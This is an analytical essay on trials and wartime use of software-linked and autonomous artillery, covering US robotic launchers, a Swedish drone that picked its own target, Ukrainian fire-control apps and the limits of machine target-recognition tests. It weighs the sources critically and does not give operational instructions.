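Army officials announced a drop from minutes to seconds after each of the 2020, 2021 and 2024 events. Each claim may be true of a different process, but the repetition suggests that the early results had not spread far into ordinary units. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that by March 2025 the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, was openly considering whether the exercise was still worth holding. The Army held it again in July 2026.

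### Accept or reject

Project Shrike, the software that drafts a call for fire from a drone's video, applies a similar idea to a small unit with a commercial drone. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute develops it with an Army AI centre. On 28 July 2025, infantry and artillery soldiers of the Pennsylvania National Guard worked with the institute to demonstrate Shrike to their leaders. Mueller (2025) explains in *AI, drones help Soldiers speed up artillery missions* that the software searched the live video, marked and located targets, and recommended how to fire on them. An operator accepted or rejected each recommendation.

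Mueller, a major writing for the Guard, says that soldiers could call for fire "in seconds instead of minutes". He gives no measured times, number of missions or error count. His baseline is an observer who uses a compass, a map and a protractor and then reads the result over a voice radio. Britain's BATES system had replaced the voice call with a data message by 1992, so some of the time saved probably comes from digital messaging, which is decades older than Shrike.

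It would be more useful to know how often the operators pressed "reject", and how often they should have. Accepting every recommendation could mean that the software was always right, or that the operators had no time to check and the button added very little. A demonstration for visiting commanders cannot show which was true, partly because it is unlikely to include a civilian vehicle, such as a farmer's truck, among the targets. Chad Hershberger, an engineer on the project, said that it still needed full tests with Guard units.

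### Launchers with nobody aboard

The Army's Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher is a HIMARS truck-mounted rocket launcher that Army engineers modified to drive and fire with nobody inside. It took its fire commands from a gunner elsewhere, whereas the Army's 2020 trial at Yuma automated the message and kept the gun crew. *Army uses human-machine integration to boost mass fires* (Southerland, 2024) reports that the launcher fired six practice rockets at Yuma over about two weeks in April 2024, three of them in a single demonstration. Soldiers of the Tennessee National Guard could steer it remotely, send it along a series of waypoints or have it travel in a convoy. It drove from a hiding place to a firing point and turned as instructed.

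The gunner still did a gunner's job, but from outside the vehicle. Southerland, writing for the Army, reports that the rockets were fired successfully but does not say how close they landed to their targets or how often a soldier had to correct the driving.

A group of companies led by Raytheon built a rival launcher, DeepStrike. It took part in a live-fire demonstration at Fort Irwin, California, in March 2025, according to *Autonomous launcher system completes live fire demo for U.S. Army* (Taylor, 2025), which relied on Raytheon's own announcement. Breaking Defense reported that the launcher followed a crewed vehicle and fired a training rocket. That October the partners exhibited two prototypes of a launcher called DeepFires. Forterra (2025), which supplies the driving software, said DeepFires could operate autonomously or with a crew.

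Soldiers of the 2nd Battalion, 18th Field Artillery Regiment tried DeepFires at Fort Irwin in July 2026. A small crew in one command vehicle directed one robotic launcher and one robotic resupply vehicle. According to an Army article on DVIDS, tactical decisions remained "entirely in the hands of the crew". In later phases, the Army wants one command vehicle to control up to four launchers and several resupply vehicles. The battalion's executive officer said that section chiefs could "theoretically" supervise multiple launchers this way, but the trial had only one. Experiments on people who supervise targeting software, covered later, are relevant to how much attention each launcher would get.

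The Army's article gives no measured results, such as how many rockets the launcher fired, how long a mission took or how often the crew had to intervene. It quotes soldiers who liked the system, mainly because the crew is kilometres away if enemy artillery destroys the launcher, which is a convincing reason. The article also claims that the arrangement greatly reduces the unit's electromagnetic signature, the radio and other emissions an enemy can detect. That is less obvious, because the command vehicle has to communicate with its launchers, and an enemy may be able to locate its transmissions. The Congressional Research Service asked about the same weakness in 2020, noting that an enemy could find the Army's networks by their signatures and attack them.

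The Marine Corps has gone further towards routine use with ROGUE-Fires, a driverless vehicle that carries missiles. An anti-ship version went to the Luzon Strait in the Philippines during a 2025 exercise, according to Defense Update. In April 2026 the company Overland AI demonstrated its driving software on a prototype, which crossed mixed terrain for several hours without manual supervision and manoeuvred with crewed vehicles. El Español's *EEUU cambia las reglas de la guerra* claims in its headline that the platform manoeuvres and fires by itself, but the article's details concern only driving and give no evidence that the software chooses targets or decides to fire.

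Autonomous driving is still useful to an artillery unit. A launcher that can steer itself around a ditch does not need a constant radio link to a driver, so it can move during jamming or radio silence. It also raises few of the objections that apply to autonomous target selection, although a heavy vehicle that makes a driving error can hurt people.

In June 2026 Forterra (2026) announced production orders for ROGUE-Fires worth $92 million, with deliveries through 2031. The vehicles will use Forterra's driving software rather than Overland's. Forterra calls this the American military's first large-scale production contract for ground vehicle autonomy. A purchase is better evidence that the customer expects the equipment to work than a demonstration is, but these orders are mainly evidence about driving.

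The Army is now looking for a lighter launcher, the Common Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher-Lite. It wants prototypes to fire live munitions at an exercise in Australia in mid-2027, The Vanguard USA reported in October 2026. Its request, quoted in Shephard Media's *US Army seeks CAML-Lite autonomous launcher prototypes for 2027 live-fire trials*, calls for "minimal human intervention" in reloading. Soldiers are not to operate or maintain the launchers at the demonstration, so the companies' own staff will presumably run them, which is an easier test than use by a tired artillery crew.

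### Guns that load and aim themselves

Howitzers have kept more of their crew than rocket launchers in these trials. Defense Update credits Sweden's truck-mounted Archer with the first "autonomous gun turret", a phrase that refers to the gun's machinery, not to who picks the target. The RCH 155, made by Europe's KNDS, has an unmanned gun module on an armoured vehicle and can fire on the move. Its two crew members sit in a separate compartment. South Korea's K9A2 is less radical. Its automated turret cuts the crew from five to three and raises the rate of fire. China's SH-16 has human and autonomous modes, but Defense Update does not explain what the gun does by itself in autonomous mode.

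These short trade-publication descriptions include no test data, so they cannot establish which gun performs best. Defense Update concedes that automation can be slower than an experienced and motivated crew. It recommends judging these guns by whether they survive, keep up their rate of fire and hit the target, rather than by how fast they complete one cycle. That seems right, and it weakens any argument for automated guns based on speed alone. A machine that loads a little more slowly may still fire more shells in a day because it doesn't get tired.

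KRIP-A, which the Ukrainian company Antabos presented in April 2026, adds automation to existing guns. It connects reconnaissance, command posts and remote control of the howitzers in one network. It is already used on the Bohdana, a Ukrainian self-propelled howitzer, and Antabos has integrated it with RM-70 rocket launchers, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A*. The gun commander's terminal controls the automatic aiming, and the developers compare the result with France's Caesar howitzer. Neither that article nor Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Automated Artillery Fire Control System Based on KRIP-A System* says that the software chooses targets. Antabos plans to extend KRIP-A to ground robots, which would move more people away from the guns.

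The company's figures on savings are hard to use. Ukrainska Pravda reports that the overall cost of hitting a target falls by about 30 per cent, while Militarnyi reports that ammunition consumption falls *to* 30 per cent. If a target normally took ten shells, a 30 per cent saving would leave seven and a reduction to 30 per cent would leave three. Both outlets attribute their figures to the developer, and neither describes the trial behind them. Better figures may eventually come from the war, as crews are already using the system.

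### A drone that chose its own target

In the Swedish demonstration of January 2026, a small drone flew over a snow-covered range, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, then flew to it and struck it with an explosive. The drone belonged to a BAE Systems Bofors programme called ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) and ran software from Scaleout Systems, a company in Uppsala. People drew the map, set the limits and pressed a button to start. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that nobody took part in selecting or attacking the target after that.

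A pilot stood by and the drone stayed connected throughout the flight. If the pilot could have stopped the attack, this was human-supervised fire. Without the pilot or the connection, the same software would have been attacking without human approval. People had also influenced the choice beforehand by setting the software's limits, much as a commander does by deciding whether trucks are worth six points or seven.

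TechRadar says that a drone able to select targets without a link is essentially immune to jamming. The demonstration did not test this, because the link stayed up. It also did not show how the software handles a scene with civilians, since TechRadar mentions no civilian vehicles among the objects on the range. The article describes one successful attack and does not give the number of attempts.

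The evidence that the strike happened as described is also thin, because the public has only a news report and no published test data. BAE Systems Bofors's release on the three-day event discusses some twenty startups and technology companies but does not mention the strike. The omission does not prove the story wrong, since a manufacturer might leave out such an attack for political reasons.

Weapons have been able to find their own targets since at least the 1990s, when Israel's Harpy entered service. It can detect and attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch. A radar's transmissions partly identify it, so software can target it more easily than a vehicle that a camera has to recognise against snow, mud or a farmyard.

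The Swedish flight matters for artillery mostly in combination with the American launchers. A drone that can rank targets could in principle report the highest-ranked one to a gun instead of attacking it, and the unmanned launchers already accept remote commands. None of these trials connected such a drone to a launcher without a person in between, so they do not directly measure how that combination would behave.

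### What the trials leave untested

Most of these accounts come from an army that wants the system or a company that sells it. The failures at Yuma are on record partly because the Army flew reporters in to watch, and even those reporters relied on officials for the timing. The main public source on DeepFires is the Army's own article, which reports no failures, but it also reports no results of any kind, so it is weak evidence that none occurred. The Army's new command network has had an outside review. GAO's *Army Modernization*, an audit for Congress, concluded in August 2026 that the Army lacked the information to evaluate whether the network could grow to full size at an acceptable cost.

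Jamming has received some attention. Murray warned before the Yuma demonstration that an enemy would attack the links and that the Army would not have "wide open pipes" for data. The Congressional Research Service asked what would happen if an enemy denied the Army the radio spectrum. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that the Army tested its new network against a simulated threat at Fort Irwin in July 2026. This is a real improvement on testing without a simulated enemy, although the people running an exercise decide how strong that enemy may be. Links can also fail without enemy interference, as happened in 2020 when a dropped connection caused a miss.

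Firing ranges are closed to the public, so a live-fire trial there cannot show how often a system would attack civilians among real traffic. Researchers could test part of the chain more safely by running the software on recorded video of towns and roads, with no weapon connected. None of the accounts of these launchers and drones describes such a test.

An enemy who adapts is even harder to reproduce. Targets on a range do not learn from the previous day's attacks. After a few weeks of losses, a real army will move its vehicles at different hours, build better decoys or park next to things the software is programmed to avoid. The success rate in the first week may then be a poor guide to the rate in the tenth. Havlík and colleagues' case of the decoys near Papravend shows that an opponent can prepare for this kind of attack before the first strike.

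There were also too few missions to reveal rare errors. Suppose a system attacks the wrong target with probability *p* on each mission, and missions are independent. The chance of *n* missions without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. That rate is 95 per cent for a single flight like the Swedish one and about 39 per cent for six firings, so even the Army launcher's six practice rockets provide little evidence of its reliability.

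For 350 flawless runs the limit falls to about 0.85 per cent, which would still allow some 85 attacks on the wrong target over 10,000 missions. The Army never claimed that its runs at Yuma were flawless. The calculation also assumes that every run tests the same program, but engineers were changing the code every night, so the final version may have completed only a handful of the 350 runs.

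## The record of software-linked artillery in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested software-linked artillery for far longer than any trial on a firing range, against an enemy who jams, hides and shoots back. Ukrainian gunners have used targeting software on phones and tablets since the fighting in the Donbas in 2014, and large numbers of reconnaissance drones since 2022. But the war was not a controlled experiment, and most of the figures come from soldiers, officials and developers who had reasons to report good results.

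### Why volunteers wrote the software

Ukraine suffered several severe defeats in the Donbas between mid-2014 and early 2015. Fontanellaz explains in *….and now something entirely different…* that Russian drones, jammers and batteries worked together well enough to shell a position within fifteen minutes of detecting it. He attributes 80 per cent of Ukrainian losses in those months to Russian artillery. The Ukrainian defence ministry had so little money that it accepted help from civilian groups, and programmers went to front-line units to ask what they needed.

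Bondar (2024), in *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, counts 11 battlefield information systems that volunteers introduced between 2014 and 2022. These systems used modern data techniques but no machine learning, so anything they achieved in the early years was not due to AI.

One of the groups was Army SOS, a charity that began by buying food for soldiers and civilians and turned to software in 2015. Its program, Kropyva (Ukrainian for "nettle"), runs on Android tablets. When a soldier marks an enemy position on a map, the program sends the position to nearby gun crews and helps them fire on it together from separate places. It also does the firing calculations. Pavlo Narozhnyi, who founded a charity called Reactive Post, told Ukrainska Pravda (2025) that Kropyva contains range tables, which crews elsewhere once looked up on paper. Soldiers also use the program to map minefields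 and find safe routes for evacuating the wounded, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Secret Weapon, 'Kropyva' Software*.

GIS Arta is mainly used to choose which gun to fire. Crews mark themselves as available, a user selects a target, and the program highlights the batteries within range. It considers the type of target and the ammunition, so it might choose a mortar team for soldiers in the open and a howitzer for a vehicle. Journalists call it "Uber for artillery". New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) traces it to ArtOS, a ballistic calculator that an artillery officer, Yaroslav Sherstyuk, wrote in his spare time in 2013. The link may be less direct, since TechSvět's *Říká se mu „dělostřelecký Uber“. Tento systém pomáhá porážet Rusy* dates the use of GIS Arta to May 2014, and Sherstyuk (2018), in *ArtOS*, was still promoting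 the older program under its own name four years later.

Delta is a shared map of the battlefield. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started it in 2016 and handed it to the defence ministry in 2023. AOS's *Artillery in the Drone Age* (2026) explains that Delta combines data from drones, electronic warfare reports and artillery units. According to Bondar, it also takes in reports from satellites, fixed cameras, scouts, allies, and residents of occupied areas who write to a chatbot. A chatbot message is much weaker evidence than live video, so planners need to know the source of each symbol on the map.

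### From a drone's video to a shot

Public accounts do not set out everything that happens after a Ukrainian drone finds a target, but the army's job advertisements describe many of the people involved. Ukrainian Ground Forces' *Artillery Reconnaissance Command Post Operator* is for someone to interpret what an artillery brigade's drone crews find. *Artillery Reconnaissance Command Post Analyst* is for someone to analyse the drone data and the reports in Delta, and *Duty Officer, Artillery Reconnaissance Command Post* is for someone to arrange with neighbouring units to look again or to attack. A recruiter has little reason to invent such jobs, so the notices are decent evidence that people still examine the drone video.

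Once someone has chosen the trucks as the target, the software can find a battery and pass on the coordinates. The gun crew then aims and fires "on the commander's orders", in the words of the notice *Gun Layer*, while the drone shows where the shells land. *Eyes of the Gods*, a Ukrainian report from the front, describes a drone crew counting the seconds and praying that the shell will land in time as they adjust fire on fast-moving enemy soldiers. In a strong wind, the drone crew may lose the drone and see nothing until a replacement arrives.

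People make at least two decisions, one when selecting the target and one at the gun, and only the person who selects the target has seen it. This matters for Kropyva-D, an upgrade that Colonel Andrii Zhuravlov, deputy chief of staff of Ukraine's artillery command, described in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's evolving missile and artillery war, from ATACMS to Bohdana howitzer* (2025). A drone sends data about a detected target to a server, which processes it and sends the result to a gun. About two minutes later the gun is aimed, and its commander presses "fire".

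The gun commander is the only person in that description. Zhuravlov was giving a quick example and may have left out an officer who approves the target. If no such officer exists, a commander who pressed the button would satisfy a rule that a human must fire the gun, while knowing almost nothing about the target.

In one respect Ukraine has added people to the chain. In 2023 the army introduced Combined Fire Support Centres, which coordinate artillery, rockets and attack drones at every level of command. Zhuravlov said the old way of deciding on targets was too slow and made poor use of reconnaissance. The centres' job has become harder because Russia increasingly sends small groups on foot through gaps in the front. Zhuravlov warned that shelling these groups can endanger Ukrainian troops if coordination with those troops is weak.

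### Twenty minutes to thirty seconds

The best-known claim about GIS Arta is that it cut the time to fire from about 20 minutes to 30–45 seconds. The claim seems to combine figures from several sources. On 14 May 2022 The Times of London reported a fall from 20 minutes to one or two, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program... "Thanks for Musk's Support"*. A 30-second figure was already circulating on social media that month. In June a trade magazine article, *Ukraine Conflict*, cited others' reports of "under a minute" and cautioned that results would vary. In May 2023 New America gave 30 to 45 seconds as a best case, without citing a source.

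In July 2022, a NATO assistant secretary-general gave another version, which Euromaidan Press reported in *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an "Artillery Uber"* (2022). The official compared Ukrainian soldiers with German and Dutch ones, not with Ukrainian soldiers before they had the software. Fontanellaz gives separate figures for Kropyva, also without a source. He writes that crews engage an unplanned target in one minute, three times faster than before, which implies that they previously took three minutes rather than 20.

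More recent reported times are longer. In December 2025, Zhuravlov gave five to seven minutes, and sometimes two. Defence Blog's *Ukraine deploys new Bohdana-BG towed howitzer in frontline units*, citing the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka, gives about six minutes.

| Account | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Business Daily, from The Times | Enemy location received | Attack begins | 1–2 minutes | 20 minutes |
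| Euromaidan Press | Not stated | Howitzer ready to fire | 50 seconds | 20 minutes for German and Dutch forces |
| New America | Target acquired | "Fire mission" | 30–45 seconds at best | No figure |
| Fontanellaz, on Kropyva | Not stated | Unplanned target engaged | 1 minute | 3 minutes (implied) |
| RBC-Ukraine, from Zhuravlov | Target detected | Target engaged | 5–7 minutes, sometimes 2 | No figure |
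| Defence Blog | Coordinates received | First shot | About 6 minutes | No figure |

Some of the disagreement arises because the sources time different steps. GIS Arta may well turn a selected target into an order within 45 seconds, and Sherstyuk claimed that ArtOS could transmit a finished command in about two seconds. Neither figure includes preparing the gun, which Zhuravlov said takes very little time if the gun is already in position and longer if it has to leave cover. The towed Bohdana, a new Ukrainian howitzer, weighs almost two and a half times as much as the American-made M777 and needs a lorry to pull it, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *This gun is like a sniper rifle* (2026). Software can do little about these delays. As drones forced more guns into hiding, the whole process of firing on a target may even have become slower while its software became faster.

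Zhuravlov's figures are the most believable of these because, as an artillery official, he had an incentive to give better ones. His command hopes Kropyva-D will cut the time to about two minutes, so the army probably did not routinely manage 45 seconds in 2022.

The 20-minute baseline has weaker support. The US Army used the same round number for its trial at Yuma, The Times called it the usual time, and the NATO official applied it to two other armies. None of these accounts mentions an independent check, and there appears to be no public data comparing timed Ukrainian missions from before and after the software was introduced.

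The difference between 45 seconds and six minutes matters a great deal against a moving truck, but either chain is fast enough if the soldiers beside the barn need half an hour to unload their ammunition.

### How many units use Kropyva

No identifiable count supports the claim that 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian artillery units use Kropyva. An article based on an interview with Artem Palyutin of Army SOS gives a figure of nearly 200,000 installations. It appeared in UNITED24 Media, which belongs to a fundraising platform for Ukraine's defence. Nobody can convert this figure into a share of artillery units, because air-defence crews and other soldiers also use the program, and one unit may have it on dozens of tablets.

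Bondar writes that some volunteer programs achieved "near-universal adoption" among the forces they were meant for. Her claim is better evidence because she has no program to promote, but she gives no percentage and does not name Kropyva.

An older claim about another program, ArtOS, shows that such percentages can be hard to interpret. The developer's page *Petro Poroshenko, President of Ukraine* (ArtOS, 2017) reports that President Poroshenko said in November 2017 that more than 70 per cent of Ukraine's artillery and missile forces used ArtOS. The page's headline applies the 70 per cent to "control authorities", which presumably means headquarters, and a program could be in every headquarters while most gun crews had never used it. Kropyva is certainly widespread, as the artillery command is now developing Kropyva-D as its own system, but the exact share is unknown.

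### Russia's reconnaissance-fire contour

Russia calls its counterpart the *reconnaissance-fire contour*. It connects drones or radars to a command post and guns, and developed from the Soviet reconnaissance-fire complex. In the pre-invasion material that Grau and Bartles studied, people still relayed the coordinates from the drone operators to the guns.

Early in the 2022 invasion, Russia assigned two gun batteries and one rocket battery to each battalion tactical group, a combined force built around a battalion. When the front stopped moving, Russia returned control of the artillery to the artillery brigades, according to RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*. Central control makes it easier to concentrate many guns on one place, but infantry requests can then go through more people.

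New America describes how Russian soldiers also improvised, spreading several smartphones across a field to record the sound of Ukrainian guns and using a tablet to work out where the sound came from. Armies used the same principle in the First World War. Ukrainian sources also reported that Russian commanders around Bakhmut used Alpine Quest, a navigation app, to locate equipment, plan attacks and coordinate with neighbouring units. New America takes this as a sign that Russia's own satellite navigation system was not good enough for real-time artillery use, though the commanders may just have found the app convenient.

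Topwar's *Король, который не умер. Артиллерия после Карабаха, Украины и эпохи дронов* (2026), an article on a partisan Russian site, describes a typical duel. A Russian crew fires three shells from a towed howitzer in about 40 seconds while a Ukrainian drone watches. The crew needs at least another two or three minutes to pack up the gun, and Ukrainian return fire lands in the fourth minute, usually before the gun has left. Ukrainian batteries face the same danger when an Orlan drone finds them and a Lancet attack drone follows. Topwar says American officers who studied the war gave a similar estimate of about three minutes for the full counter-battery cycle.

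The duel is a composite rather than a measured engagement, but it shows why gunners care about saving small amounts of time. A crew that needs three and a half minutes to fire and leave can lose its gun to return fire that lands after three minutes, but will already be gone if it lands after five.

Russia has since shifted much of its fire support from guns to drones. Dagens' *Putin's artillery in trouble as Ukraine destroys more Russian guns* cites Narozhnyi's March 2026 estimate that Russian artillery was firing about 3,000 shells a day, down from 5,200 the year before. He suggested that Russia was running short of ammunition and that Ukrainian attacks on depots and supply routes had worsened the shortage. UNIAN's *Росія впроваджує нову тактику для вирішення проблем з артилерією*, a digest of a Forbes article, reports that Russian troops now operate in smaller, more scattered units and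 rely more on drones for fire support. Russia is also experimenting with ground robots that carry an 82-millimetre mortar.

### Jamming

Russian electronic warfare was surprisingly weak at the start of the invasion and improved once the front settled. According to New America, Russian forces blocked Ukrainian radars and radio links, disrupted the large Bayraktar TB2 drones, and jammed the satellite navigation of the small quadcopters that spotted for artillery. Russia also attacked Ukraine's satellite terminals when the invasion began, and Fontanellaz reports that Ukraine switched to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which kept Kropyva running.

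Satellite-guided ammunition also became less effective. Zhuravlov said that Excalibur, an American guided shell, was meant to hit each target with a single shot, until the enemy found countermeasures. He added that electronic warfare had "significantly reduced" the effectiveness of precision weapons, including Excalibur, the Vulcano shell and GMLRS rockets. He gave no hit rates, so his account doesn't show how large the reduction was. It is still good evidence of a decline, because Ukraine was asking its partners for these weapons and had little to gain from criticizing them.

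Weapon-assignment software would have to keep up with such changes. If its data still show that one Excalibur shell destroys one target, it will keep recommending Excalibur after jamming has made it a poor choice. A gunner who saw the last three shells miss would probably stop using them sooner.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that software that can navigate without a pilot's constant control or a stable radio link raised attack drones' success rate from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. CSIS based the paper on interviews with military officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell this software. The paper also notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point, so accuracy may have improved less than the success rate. The software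 flies the drone to a target but does not necessarily choose the target.

An ordinary shell has no satellite receiver to jam, which is one reason Ukraine keeps its guns. But the drone that finds the target and corrects the fire can still be jammed, so these shells are most useful against fixed targets, such as a bunker that a drone located the day before.

### Guns in a war of attack drones

Altman (2026) writes in *The Evolving Role Of Ukraine's Artillery In The Age Of Drones* that drones had "dethroned" artillery at the front by September 2026. A Ukrainian officer estimates that drones carry out about 95 per cent of strikes but says the army cannot simply give up artillery, according to Charter97's Russian-language digest of Altman's article, *Украина изменила роль артиллерии на поле боя* (2026).

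Arty Green, another Ukrainian officer, used the same percentage to argue the opposite. In the undated EMPR interview *Precision-guided munitions are an argument*, he attributes about 95 per cent of casualties in the war to artillery. The first officer was counting strikes and Green was counting casualties, probably in different years. A drone that chases a single soldier makes one strike, and an hour of shelling might also count as one. In *The Artillery Application by the Defense Forces of Ukraine* (2025), Taranets, who works for the General Staff, and Fylypenko still called artillery the main means of destroying enemy troops and equipment.

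Attack drones have almost certainly taken over much of artillery's work, but none of these claims establishes artillery's share of losses in late 2026.

Gunners say their daily work has changed greatly. A sergeant who commands a Krab, a Polish self-propelled howitzer, told NV's *The gods of war are still here* that five soldiers used to cook, rest and spend winter nights inside the vehicle. His crew has since spent nearly half a day fighting off attack drones before it could escape with the gun. He estimates that well-trained soldiers can shoot down up to 90 per cent of attacking drones, which sounds optimistic. He says shells frighten him more than drones because he can hear them coming.

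Crews no longer gather their guns in large batteries, since a few shots can reveal a position and attract drones. They prepare camouflaged shelters in advance. Zhuravlov thinks towed guns are more likely to survive than self-propelled ones because they are easier to hide. This counts somewhat against the large robotic launchers that American soldiers have been testing, although losing one would not kill a crew.

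Ammunition shortages also changed how Ukraine fires. Within months of the invasion, the army was running out of Soviet-calibre shells, and Zhuravlov said it moved from massed fire to precise attacks on important targets. A battery with few shells depends more on accurate coordinates.

None of the public accounts documents artillery on either side firing without human approval. CSIS found that around the end of 2024 full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield and people still made the decisions to attack. Later announcements are consistent with this. In June 2026 an airborne corps presented a new artillery command system, Prometheus (not the American program of that name), as a way for commanders to decide faster, according to 7th Rapid Response Corps' *"Prometheus" brings firepower* (2026). The public accounts also don't describe KRIP-A, the Ukrainian system that aims howitzers automatically,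 as picking targets.

It is less clear how autonomous Russia's mortar robots are. UNIAN reports that they can carry out fire missions remotely or "semi-autonomously", which could refer only to the driving. Ukraine wants to automate everything up to the decision to attack. CSIS describes the first step as connecting reconnaissance drones, attack drones and artillery in a single chain, and expects that the human role could later shift towards higher-level supervision.

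### Separating the software from everything else

Ukrainian artillery changed in many ways at once. Narozhnyi says observers mostly corrected fire with binoculars and laser rangefinders until 2022, when reconnaissance drones and Starlink became standard. Western guns and counter-battery radars also arrived, followed by the new fire support centres. New America credits GIS Arta with helping Ukraine overcome Russia's advantage in guns, which reached 20 to one in some places. The software may have helped, but any of the other changes could have produced part of the same effect. Ebbutt (2023) reported for Janes that Gerard Elzinga, a NATO official, thought Ukraine's progress with digital systems owed as much to cultural attitudes as to technology.

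Another explanation is the quantity of fire. Jack Watling, an analyst at the British think-tank RUSI, said that "two brigades of artillery firing all their barrels every day" blunted the Russian advance north of Kyiv (RUSI, *The war in Ukraine shows how technology is changing the battlefield*, 2023).

A fair test would compare similar brigades that had the same guns, drones and shells, with the software in only some of them. The years when units were adopting Kropyva one after another would have been a good time to run one. If the program really has reached 95 per cent of artillery units, few units without it are left for comparison.

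Even the number of Russian artillery losses is uncertain. UNIAN reports visual confirmation of more than 1,700 systems destroyed or disabled, while Ukraine estimates over 34,000, about twenty times as many. Many losses are never photographed, and armies tend to overcount their successes, so the true number is probably in between. Neither figure separates the guns destroyed by artillery from those destroyed by drones.

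Video overrepresents drone strikes relative to shelling, because an attack drone films its own approach to the target, while a shell's impact is recorded only if someone else films it. Topwar makes this point about the Nagorno-Karabakh war, where drone videos appeared online almost in real time and hardly anyone posted footage of shelling. By its reading of the loss records, attack drones caused only about a third of Armenian equipment losses. The site is defending artillery's reputation, but the bias is real and presumably affects footage from Ukraine too.

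Little is publicly known about these systems' failures because of secrecy. *Ukraine Conflict* described repeated Russian attempts to hack GIS Arta as unsuccessful, and Fontanellaz wrote much the same about Kropyva. Palyutin was more open about his own program, telling UNITED24 Media, "We have [had] situations when Russians take our information." He did not explain what they took or whether anyone died as a result.

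The most serious gap in these accounts is that none gives the number of missions in which the software directed accurate fire at the wrong target, or compares it with the number before the software was introduced. A Ukrainian crew that shelled a farmer's trucks by mistake would have no reason to post the video, and Russia would have a strong reason to publicise such an attack whether or not it had happened.

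## Tests of machine target recognition

The accounts from Ukraine don't include counts of attacks on the wrong target, but researchers can measure one likely cause, recognition errors, by running the software on images whose contents they already know. In recent tests, the software did well on images like those it was trained on and much worse on unfamiliar ones. The number of wrong targets also depends on how many harmless objects are in view, which test scores usually leave out.

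### Detecting, naming and judging

To train a recogniser, people draw a box around each vehicle in thousands of images and label it. A training program then adjusts the recogniser until its own boxes and labels mostly match theirs. Modern War Institute (2026) compares this to a child who calls every truck a car at age one and may know individual models by three, though a child also learns what trucks are for. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, explains that the software compares camera images with preloaded examples and does not "understand" a situation as an operator does.

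The recogniser draws boxes around objects in a frame of drone video and gives each box a label and a confidence score. It discards any box that scores below a threshold, which someone has to choose.

Detecting the three trucks beside the barn means marking three vehicles in the right place, and identifying their type means labelling them as military trucks. Judging whether they are lawful targets also requires knowing who is using them and who else is nearby, which the image may not show. CSIS describes an American drone, the Skydio X10D, whose infrared camera can help an operator tell whether a vehicle was running recently. That helps rule out an abandoned wreck, but it doesn't distinguish a military truck from a farmer's truck that was also driven recently.

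Researchers score detection and naming because they can check the answers against the image. None of the recent tests scored the legal judgement.

### What the scores mean

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition in radar images, gives the traditional measures. The *detection rate* is the share of real targets that the software flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of other objects that it flags. Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise both. A detection rate therefore means little by itself, since software that flagged every object in view would have a rate of 100 per cent.

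Many recent tests report *average precision* (AP). Precision is the share of flagged objects that are correct, and it usually falls as testers lower the confidence threshold and the software finds more objects. AP averages precision over that whole range. A score of 100 means the software found every object before it flagged anything wrong.

A box counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with the one a person drew. The lenient version of AP requires the shared area to be at least half the total area the two boxes cover. The strict version averages the scores at ten minimum overlaps, from 50 to 95 per cent. Software with an AP of 27 may have found many more than 27 per cent of the vehicles, because false alarms and badly drawn boxes also lower the score.

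### Tests on images from the air

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent test. Researchers from European institutes and arms companies tested eight families of freely available recognisers on military video. The recognisers had been trained on civilian images, and the video could not have been in their training data. Drones filmed part of it at a military site in France, and the rest was filmed from ground level near Kongsberg in Norway, partly in snow. The video showed people, tanks, self-propelled howitzers, armoured carriers, cars and vans.

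The test was easy in one respect, because all vehicles counted as "vehicle" and the software did not have to tell a tank from a van. Even so, the best score on aerial video was 27.1 on the lenient measure. The recogniser with that score had received extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities, and it scored 17.5 without it. The same training lowered its score on the ground-level video from 26.9 to 18.9.

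Small objects were the hardest to recognise. On the strict measure, no recogniser scored above 10 for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air. A seven-metre truck would be that small in a video frame 1,920 pixels wide covering 420 metres of ground, and such a view is not unusual for a drone looking for targets.

These scores probably understate what an army could achieve, since it would train the software on military vehicles. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. The software scored lower on some tanks because the box it drew left out the gun barrel, an error that wouldn't matter when targeting artillery. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. The researchers left newer models that combine images and language for later work.

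Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, measured how much better a recogniser performs on familiar kinds of images. They trained it to find vehicles in infrared images from three collections of drone footage. On new images from the same collections, it scored 63.3 on the strict measure. They then tested it on two collections not used in training, one similar to the training footage and one filmed from a much lower height.

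| Training images | Score on the similar collection | Score on the very different collection |
|---|---|---|
| The original three collections only | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Plus colour images from the new collection, converted to look like infrared (best result) | 62.4 | 41.6 |
| Plus real infrared images from the new collection | 67.5 | 52.3 |

The recogniser's score fell to 25.6 on the low-altitude footage even though vehicles looked larger in it, so a lack of pixels did not cause the drop. Part of the drop occurred because the footage was harder, as the recogniser reached only 52.3 even after training on images from it. The remaining drop of nearly 27 points occurred because the recogniser had not trained on those images. An army can recover much of that loss by collecting local images, but people must first fly a drone over the area and label the footage.

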